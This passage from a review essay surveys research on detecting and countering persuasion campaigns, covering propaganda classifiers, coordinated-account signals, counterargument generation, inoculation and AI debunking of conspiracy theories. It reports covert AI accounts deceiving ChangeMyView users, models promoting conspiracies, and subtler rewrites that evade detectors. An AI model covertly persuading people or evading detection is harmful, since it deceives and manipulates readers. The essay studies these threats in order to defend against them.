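The detectors were of no use on human replies from ChangeMyView, since a program that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 0.667. This is probably because the experiment confused trying to persuade with succeeding. The "non-persuasive" replies seem to be those that won no delta, but their writers were trying to persuade too. A perfect detector of attempted persuasion would therefore answer "yes" to every reply in the test and also score 0.667.

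The news results are a fairer test, and they show how much detection depends on obvious wording. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores imply that it detected roughly 60% to 70% of the human originals but only a quarter to a third of the subtler versions. Two annotators judged that about 98% of a sample of the AI texts contained persuasion and followed the instructions. Nobody measured whether the subtler versions still changed readers' minds, so some may have been harder to detect because they were less persuasive.

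The high scores for text written from a summary may also overstate how well detectors recognise persuasion. People wrote the non-persuasive half of every test, while in the AI conditions a machine wrote all the persuasive texts, so a detector could raise its score by responding to machine-like style.

### Techniques and fallacies

Detectors of manipulation usually look for particular techniques. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 44 teams submitted systems for finding propaganda techniques in news. Professional annotators had marked 8,981 snippets in 536 articles and labelled each with one of 14 techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling, appeal to fear, or the black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones).

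The competition had two parts. In the first, a system had to find the span of text that contained a technique, with partial credit for overlap. If the annotators had marked "stupid and petty" and the system marked only "petty", it would get some credit. In the second, the system received a marked snippet and had to name the technique. The best F1 scores were 0.52 for finding spans and 0.62 for naming techniques. (The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software, which changed the scores but not the ranking to any great extent.)

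The average combines very different scores for individual techniques. The system that was best at naming techniques had an F1 of 0.77 for loaded language and 0.74 for name-calling, but only 0.25 for a group that includes the straw man, in which a writer refutes a distorted version of an opponent's position. Loaded language is often visible in one or two words, whereas recognising a straw man requires knowing what the opponent said. The hardest techniques also had the fewest examples, which probably contributed to their low scores.

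SemEval-2023 Task 3 extended this approach to more languages and labelled whole paragraphs. Its techniques fall into six broad strategies, which Modzelewski and colleagues list as attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. They define justification as a statement with a supporting explanation or appeal. By that definition, almost any claim with a premise would count, including the honest reply about library visitors. These labels are therefore better for detecting attempts to persuade than for detecting manipulation.

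Newer studies have not solved the problem of rare techniques. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), a simple classifier based on character sequences had an F1 of 0.68 for loaded language in Polish and 0.32 in Russian. It scored zero for guilt by association in all three languages tested, each of which had only 22 to 32 examples of it. Large language models without training examples did moderately well on the six broad strategies. In Pittiglio's *Leveraging Context for Multimodal Fallacy Classification in Political Debates* (2025), adding audio to the transcript did not improve fallacy classification, with an F1 of 0.444 from the transcript alone and 0.440 from both.

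*PCoT* (2025) uses technique labels to help detect disinformation. A language model decides whether each persuasion strategy is present and explains its answer, and this analysis then informs a judgement about the whole text. The labels are reasonable as one clue among several, but accurate reports can use loaded language and false ones can be neutrally worded.

### Would argument structure help?

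Unlike a fallacy classifier, a structural model labels the relations between statements. The system in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), for example, classifies each ordered pair of statements as support, attack or no relation. Suppose one person wants the library closed because it costs £400,000 a year, and another because a famous singer wants it closed. Both arguments consist of one premise supporting a claim, so their graphs are identical. A fallacy classifier should flag only the second, as an appeal to a false authority. *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills* (2023) notes that good structure is necessary for a good argument but not sufficient.

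The two kinds of label could still complement each other. *Argument-based Detection and Classification of Fallacies in Political Debates* (Goffredo, Chaves Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) tested this on US presidential debates from 1960 to 2020. The systems had to find fallacies and assign them to six types, with or without labels for claims, premises, support and attack.

| Model | F1 from text alone | F1 with argument labels |
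|---|---|---|
| BERT with one recurrent layer | 0.470 | 0.514 |
| BERT with two recurrent layers | 0.550 | 0.561 |
| Best model of each kind | 0.724 | 0.739 |

The argument labels helped the weakest model most. The model in the last row, which scored 0.739, also received the part of speech of each word, so its score does not isolate the effect of the labels. Versions of it with only one kind of extra information scored between 0.692 and 0.721, no better than the best model that used text alone. Each score is an average of three runs, so a difference of 0.015 is weak evidence of a benefit.

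The argument labels also came from human annotators. A moderation tool would have to extract them automatically, and programs such as AMPERSAND make many errors about relations. The fallacy labels are uncertain too. *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates*, an earlier paper by Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues, reports agreement between three annotators on four types of fallacy, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.46 for appeals to emotion to 0.60 for slogans. Appeals to emotion, the least reliable of the four labels, made up 1,016 of the paper's 1,628 fallacies.

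### What comes before a personal attack

Most ChangeMyView datasets lack the comments that moderators deleted. In *Before Name-calling* (2018), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues obtained these comments with Reddit's cooperation and used them to study ad hominem arguments, which attack the opponent instead of the opponent's position. They treated a comment as ad hominem if moderators had removed it for being rude or hostile. They found 3,866 such comments among about two million posts and comments, or 0.2%. Crowd workers who judged a balanced sample of 452 comments agreed with the moderators' labels 88% of the time.

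A neural network distinguished these comments from others with 81% accuracy, also on balanced data. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of comment in ordinary discussions, fewer than 1% of the comments it flagged would be attacks, because attacks are so rare. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the moderators missed some attacks and because the network was trained on comments chosen to resemble each other, which are harder to tell apart than ordinary ones.

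Habernal and colleagues then tried to predict an attack before it happened. They took threads between two people that ended in either an ad hominem comment or a delta, and gave a network only the three comments before the ending. The network predicted the ending correctly 72% of the time, on 2,582 balanced examples. From its attention weights, the researchers compiled a list of likely triggers:

- swear words used for emphasis
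- direct commands, such as telling someone to look something up
- accusations of using propaganda or fallacies, or of not reading the other person's comments
- restating the opponent's position in the writer's own terms
- complaints about missing evidence
- sarcasm and capital letters

Several of these, such as challenging someone's evidence or restating their view, are ordinary moves in a debate rather than insults. They attack the opponent's reasoning, which is the kind of attack structural models are meant to capture. But the network received only words, without labels for claims, premises or relations, so the result doesn't show that explicit structure improves detection. Attention weights are also weak evidence about causes. Words such as "racism" and "abortion" led the network to wrongly predict attacks in threads that ended with a delta.

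The 72% figure looks more useful than it is because every thread in the sample ended in either an attack or a delta, whereas most threads end in neither. About two thirds of the people who wrote an ad hominem comment had not taken part in the thread before, so there was no earlier exchange with the target that could have given a warning. Most importantly for detecting campaigns, rudeness is a poor sign of a deliberate persuader, who has good reason to stay polite. Habernal and colleagues acknowledge that they left out participants' overall activity, which might have identified spammers and trolls.

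### Automated and coordinated accounts

A text's style can provide some evidence that a machine wrote it. Modzelewski and colleagues compared 1,500 human-written persuasive texts with AI versions of them on 196 measures of style. The AI versions had more varied vocabulary, less repetition, more content words and fewer function words. They also tended to have more commas and dashes. Subtler AI versions used "might" more often, while stronger ones used more words such as "best" and "worst". Many of these differences were large, at around one standard deviation.

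The comparison doesn't separate the style of AI persuasion from the style of AI writing in general. It also covers only four models, all well behind current ones, and newer models may write differently. Machine-written text isn't proof of a campaign either, since someone may ask a chatbot to tidy up a reply that states their real views. A campaign can also pay people to write its posts, which would then contain no AI text.

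Coordination is a property of a group of accounts, so the evidence for it has to come from comparing them. There are three main kinds:

- **Text.** Several accounts may post similar wording, or one account may describe itself in ways that can't all be true.
- **Timing.** Accounts may post together repeatedly, or at a pace that no person could keep up.
- **Account history.** Accounts may have started at about the same time, or have no interests apart from the campaign's subject.

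Similar wording, close timing and a lack of account history all have innocent explanations. A news story can prompt thousands of strangers to post the same argument within an hour, and a new user has no history. Combining the signals helps because each one raises the odds. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to a campaign, and each signal appears in 80% of those accounts and 20% of ordinary ones. An account with one signal has about a 4% chance of belonging to the campaign. If the signals are independent, an account with all three has odds of (1/99) × 4 × 4 × 4, or about a 39% chance. In practice the signals would overlap, since a news story affects both wording and timing, so the true chance would be lower.

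Argument structure might add a fourth signal. Accounts that share a script could use different words but give the same premises for the same claim, in the same order, and an argument graph might reveal the match when word overlap doesn't. But people who hold the same view tend to borrow arguments from each other. Neither Habernal and colleagues nor Modzelewski and colleagues tested whether structure helps to identify coordinated accounts, and the models trained on deltas weren't designed to do this. A fair test would start with a detector that already uses text, timing and account history, add structural features, and measure any improvement on confirmed campaigns. The comparison group would have to include unconnected people who argue for the same position, or the detector might learn to recognise an opinion instead of coordination.

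The Zurich experiment suggests that persuasion campaigns are hard to detect in practice, because the moderators learned of the AI accounts from the researchers after about four months.

### Adversaries who adapt

Detectors are usually tested as if no one were trying to evade them. The people running a campaign can change its behaviour once they know or guess what a detector looks for, so accuracy on last year's campaigns may overstate accuracy on this year's. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news fell from 0.74 to 0.40 after the models rewriting the texts were given a single general instruction to be subtler. Those models had no feedback from the detectors, so the result doesn't show what a determined adversary could do.

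A persuader can easily change wording, especially with a language model, but a long and consistent account history takes time to build. Argument structure is probably harder to change than wording and easier than account history. A persuader can easily reorder premises, but may find it harder to abandon the claims that the campaign exists to promote. If so, structure might remain a useful signal for longer than style, though this is speculation until someone tests it against campaigns that adapt.

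As covert accounts adapt to look more like ordinary users, a detector that keeps catching the same share of covert accounts will also wrongly flag more ordinary users. Da San Martino and colleagues warn that automatic systems may detect propaganda where there is none, and they recommend using such tools to teach readers to recognise propaganda techniques for themselves.

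## Countering persuasive messages

A reader can answer a persuasive message without knowing who is behind it, which moderators need to know before they ban anyone. A false alarm also does less harm when the response is a counterargument rather than a ban. Readers could use the structure of the argument to decide which reason to check first.

### Finding the premise that carries the argument

Suppose a leaflet argues that a town should close its library because everything in it is available online and every household has internet access. The argument needs both premises, so refuting either one is enough to defeat it. Checking the first would mean going through the whole collection, but a survey of visitors could settle the second. If the leaflet adds that the building costs £400,000 a year, that is a separate reason for closing the library, which the survey would not refute.

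A defence guided by structure would therefore have three steps:

1. Find the premise whose removal would weaken the conclusion most.
2. Check it against the evidence.
3. Answer it, and explain what its failure means for the conclusion.

The check also determines how to reply. If the premise is false, the reply should attack the premise, which argumentation theorists call undermining. If the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, the reply should attack the inference between them, which is called undercutting.

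Programs still misjudge too often which statements support or attack others to do the first step reliably. Two studies of ChangeMyView instead train models to pick which sentences to attack, using the ones challengers have chosen as examples.

### Attackable sentences

The Attentive Interaction Model had to infer an OP's vulnerable regions from deltas alone. In *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) labelled the sentences directly, using discussions from 2014 to 2019. A sentence counts as attacked if a direct reply quotes it, or if one sentence of the reply repeats at least four of its less common words. It counts as successfully attacked if that reply, or a later comment beneath it, won a delta. To reduce noise, they didn't count successes from replies with more than three quotations. In a check of 500 comments, challengers almost never quoted a sentence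 just to agree with it.

In the 156 attacks the researchers examined, the most common objection (19%) was that the sentence was true but didn't support the main claim. Challengers also objected that the sentence overlooked contrary cases (18%) or had exceptions (17%). They called the sentence false in only 12% of the attacks, so a defence based on fact-checking alone would miss most objections.

The table shows how some features of a sentence change the odds that challengers attack it, and the odds that an attack succeeds. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

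| Sentence in the post | Odds of an attack multiplied by | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" or "how" question | 1.77* | 1.27* |
| Negative sentiment | 1.34* | 1.00 |
| Hypothetical | 1.29* | 1.07 |
| Definition | 1.04 | 1.32* |
| Expression of confusion | 0.97 | 1.29* |
| Personal story | 0.70* | 1.09* |
| Citation | 0.53* | 1.17* |

Challengers tend to attack negative and hypothetical sentences, but these attacks are no more successful than others. They tend to avoid citations and personal stories, although attacks on these succeed slightly more often. Jo and colleagues suggest that people change their minds when a belief they thought was well supported turns out not to be. They also looked up similar statements on Kialo and found that sentences resembling much-debated claims were better targets.

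These associations don't show that attacking a different part of a post would change the outcome. Few people attack citations, and those who do may know the subject well. The analysis controls for a post's topic but not for its author, and an OP who admits to being confused may be easier to persuade no matter which sentence a challenger attacks.

The researchers then trained models to rank the sentences of a post. The table shows the results for successful attacks on 1,064 test posts. These posts average 16 sentences, about two of which were successfully attacked. Three undergraduates ranked sentences in samples of such posts.

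| Method | First choice correct | At least one of top three correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18.9% | 45.0% | 0.501 |
| Longest sentence first | 22.3% | 52.1% | 0.557 |
| Logistic regression on sentence features | 24.2% | 54.5% | 0.593 |
| BERT | 28.3% | 57.2% | 0.620 |
| Undergraduates | 27.8% | 54.2% | – |

BERT does about as well as the students and six points better than choosing the longest sentence, but its first choice is wrong more than 70% of the time. The test is also easier than real use because every post in it contains at least one successfully attacked sentence, while a defender would have to recognise when a message has no weak premise.

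The models have no information about how sentences relate to each other. The most common objection concerns one such relation, between a sentence and the main claim, but the researchers left it out of their features because programs couldn't measure it reliably. They suggest that adding support relations might improve the predictions.

Countering a covert campaign also means persuading a different audience. The campaign's author has no intention of changing their mind, so the people worth persuading are the bystanders. Deltas show which sentences a sincere OP will give up, but bystanders may care about different reasons.

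### Generating a counterargument

Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021), in *Argument Undermining*, built a program that finds the weakest sentence in a post and writes a reply to it. The program treats the post's title as the claim and every sentence below it as a premise. BERT processes each sentence together with the title and scores its weakness, and training adjusts the scores of all the sentences in a post together. GPT, a small language model from 2018, then writes the reply.

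Challengers had attacked the program's top-ranked sentence in 50.6% of posts, compared with 48.7% for the earlier BERT model. A sentence counted as "weak" if somebody quoted it, whether or not they won a delta. The program therefore learns which sentences challengers usually attack, and the odds in the first table suggest that this is a poor guide to which attacks succeed.

To test whether a target helps, three annotators compared 50 replies from this program with replies from a version trained without marked premises. In this test, the program's target was the sentence a real challenger had quoted. At least two of the three annotators considered its reply the more appropriate counterargument in 28 cases (56%) and the other version's in 22 (44%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

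A second study compared the complete program with an older system that writes a general rebuttal, using 100 posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the program scored 2.65 for correctness (whether a reply is relevant and actually disagrees) and the older system scored 1.81. Neither system was ready for use. For example, one of the program's replies, on free speech, ends "i am not free of speech". Alshomary and colleagues attribute the program's higher score to its focus on a weak premise, but only their program used a pretrained language model, which could also explain the difference.

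Newer models write fluently, and people rate their replies much more highly. *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) compared replies on coverage, clarity, persuasiveness and accuracy, and found that some from language models matched or surpassed those written by people. In *ArgBench* (2026), three annotators rated four models' answers to 50 ChangeMyView posts for relevance and for how well they argued and countered the post. These quality ratings don't show whether anyone who held the opposing view changed their mind.

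Readers may also favor qualities that have little to do with structure. *ARGUS*, a 2026 argument-writing system unrelated to the storytelling study of the same name, plans its persuasion strategies before writing. In a comparison covering 30 propositions, readers preferred its arguments to those of four other methods that used the same language model. Their comments suggest that analogies and vivid narration were part of the reason.

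Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tested structure and appeal separately. They collected 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. Formal rules determined the logical winner of each debate, and crowd workers made 9,702 comparisons of how persuasive the debaters were. Language models dominated the crowd's ranking but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. Giving the models retrieved documents or several cooperating agents widened the gap. A defender may therefore win the argument logically and still fail to persuade the audience, much as argument strength failed to predict votes on debate.org.

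### Warning readers in advance

Inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for misleading messages. It warns them that someone may try to manipulate them, then shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

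The effect was smaller in a field study of 22,632 YouTube users. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the strongest result was for false dichotomies, with a Cohen's h of 0.13. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions. If half of viewers recognised the technique without a video, an h of 0.13 would mean that about 56% or 57% recognised it with one.

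*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long such effects last. One used a text that prepared readers for a misleading petition about the scientific consensus on climate change. Another used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread mild, humorous misinformation themselves. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference from a control group in standard deviations.

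| Method | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

The text lost more than half its effect within a month. For people who read it again after about eight days, the effect was 0.48 at 29 days, but this wasn't significantly different from the effect for those who read it once. The videos could also remain effective for a month. The amount people remembered predicted the lasting effect better than their motivation to resist did, which suggests that reminders should help.

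People can recognise a persuasive technique and still be persuaded by it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that inoculation has its strongest effects on recognition, and that a warning can backfire if people see it as manipulation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports weaker results when people scroll past many posts, which is closer to how they would encounter a campaign.

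Some of the techniques in the videos are structural flaws, such as the false dichotomy, which depends on the premise that there are only two options. But the videos teach people to recognise types of flaw, while a structural defence would teach them to find the premise that a particular conclusion depends on. A direct test would compare the two kinds of training on messages that contain no familiar technique, such as an honest-looking argument with one invented statistic.

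### Conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs

A conversation can address the reasons a person gives for a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people about a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell even among people whose views were deeply entrenched.

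The journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. In the corrected data, the reduction was still about 20% and still persisted for two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

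The main result therefore looks sound, and related experiments extend it. An experiment with 1,224 people published by the ADL found that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. Two months is still a short time to test whether the effect lasts, since the effects of AI persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had mostly disappeared after five to ten months.

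*Just the facts* assigned each of 1,297 people to one of eight versions of the conversation to test which features matter. The effect survived when the AI wrote concisely, when it announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence, so evidence seems essential. *Dialogues on Democracy* found no significant difference between conversations tailored to information and those tailored to values among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud.

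Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when little evidence was available. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more belief fell after the debunking conversation than in each comparison group.

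| Event | Participants | Compared with an unrelated conversation | Compared with a list of known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 472 | 7.0 points (d = 0.38) | 5.6 points (d = 0.32) |
| Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 points (d = 0.37) | 6.5 points (d = 0.35) |

Of these results, the comparison with a list of facts comes closest to testing targeting. Both groups received information, but only the conversation could be tailored to each person's own reasons. It could also hold people's attention for longer, build rapport and include questions, so targeting may not explain the whole difference. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, reported by PsyPost, also suggests that targeting helps. Challenging specific details of a theory, such as dates and numbers, worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering another explanation for the events also helped.

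There is less evidence that the conversations affect beliefs about later events. Participants who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI had about half the odds of seeing a cover-up in a second incident two months later, compared with the control groups. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

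None of these experiments varied argument structure. Costello and colleagues labelled the AI's sentences for strategies such as evidence, rapport and open questions, but didn't record which premise each sentence attacked. An experiment could test whether the choice of premise matters by randomly selecting which of a person's premises the AI answers.

### The same tools in a persuader's hands

Conversations can spread conspiracy theories as well as weaken them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models substantially changed beliefs in both directions, and arguing against a theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted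 conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward.

Debunking produced more large changes of belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. But these safeguards only help if the persuader can't remove them, and someone running an open model can write their own instructions.

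Tools that help ordinary writers argue can also be misused. *Persua* (2022) is an interactive system that coaches writers with arguments that won deltas on ChangeMyView. It compares the persuasion strategies in a user's draft with those in successful examples. The research included a survey of 123 forum users, interviews with five debating experts and a test with 36 people, whose arguments improved more with Persua than with a simpler system. This is a small study, but it shows the appeal of such tools for people who have a good case and struggle to express it. However, an organisation could use the same coaching to write messages from twenty invented residents.

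A model that is too inaccurate for a moderator can still help a persuader. Suppose 5% of a campaign's drafts would persuade their target, and a model ranks drafts with an AUC of 0.70. If its scores follow normal curves, sending only the top-ranked draft of every ten would raise the success rate to about 12%. Most of the drafts sent would still fail, but that does the persuader almost no harm, whereas a moderator's false alarm punishes an innocent person.

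The real gain would probably be smaller. Published AUCs come from replies by different people to different posts, but drafts that one model writes for one target will be more alike. The Zurich experiment is also some reason for doubt, because replies from a model trained on winning comments earned fewer deltas than generic replies.

The first argument for open release is that others can check the work. People found the problems in the conspiracy data because the dataset was public and its results were hard to reproduce. Publishing code also lets forums and independent researchers test defences without relying on AI companies. The added risk may be low, because a persuader who can already use a capable language model gains little from a sentence ranker that does about as well as undergraduates. Jo and colleagues released their data and code, and note that writers could use the rankings to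 strengthen their own arguments.

One argument for restraint in releasing persuasion models is that a model trained on deltas doesn't distinguish an accurate premise from an invented one, yet can rank thousands of drafts with little compute. Nobody can recall a released model if a better version turns out to be dangerous. The people who wrote the training data also joined a forum for good-faith discussion, and may not want their conversations used to train covert persuaders.

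Publishing the finding that attacks on definitions succeed more often than attacks on other sentences helps readers at least as much as it helps campaigns. But releasing a model trained to maximise belief change, with its weights and a ready-made system for contacting people, helps persuaders far more than it helps anyone checking the research. Researchers could publish their methods, aggregate results and test data, and give access to the strongest persuasion models only for approved studies.

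### What a forum can do without a model

A forum can require people to disclose when AI wrote a reply. Honest users should lose little by complying, because debunking worked in *Just the facts* even when the AI stated its aim, and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also works when people think they are talking to a human. Covert persuaders will ignore the rule, as the Zurich researchers did, but it still gives moderators clear grounds for removing an account without judging its arguments.

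Account checks make false identities harder to set up. A forum could require a minimum account age, a confirmed email address or some history of ordinary participation before someone can reply to a post. People running a campaign can still prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones, and strict checks would also exclude newcomers and people who need anonymity to discuss a sensitive subject. Light checks for everyone, with stricter ones for accounts that post unusually often, would exclude fewer of these users.

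Posting limits do little by themselves. The Zurich accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months, or roughly 15 a day in total. Three accounts could have kept up that pace under a limit of five comments a day per account. Limits become useful when account checks make each additional account hard to create.

A forum can also reduce the advantage of speed. Early replies are more likely to win deltas, and a language model can write a reply in seconds. Moderators could hold all direct replies for the first hour and then show them in random order, so that an answer that took someone 40 minutes wouldn't appear below a dozen instant ones just because it came later. The delay would use up one of the three hours in which OPs are expected to respond, so the forum might have to extend that period.

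Finally, the forum could ask challengers to quote the sentence they dispute. Jo and colleagues found that successful challengers were 1.5 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to quote specific sentences. Quoting may not have caused their success, but it shows readers which premise is in dispute, so they can see whether the reply answers it.
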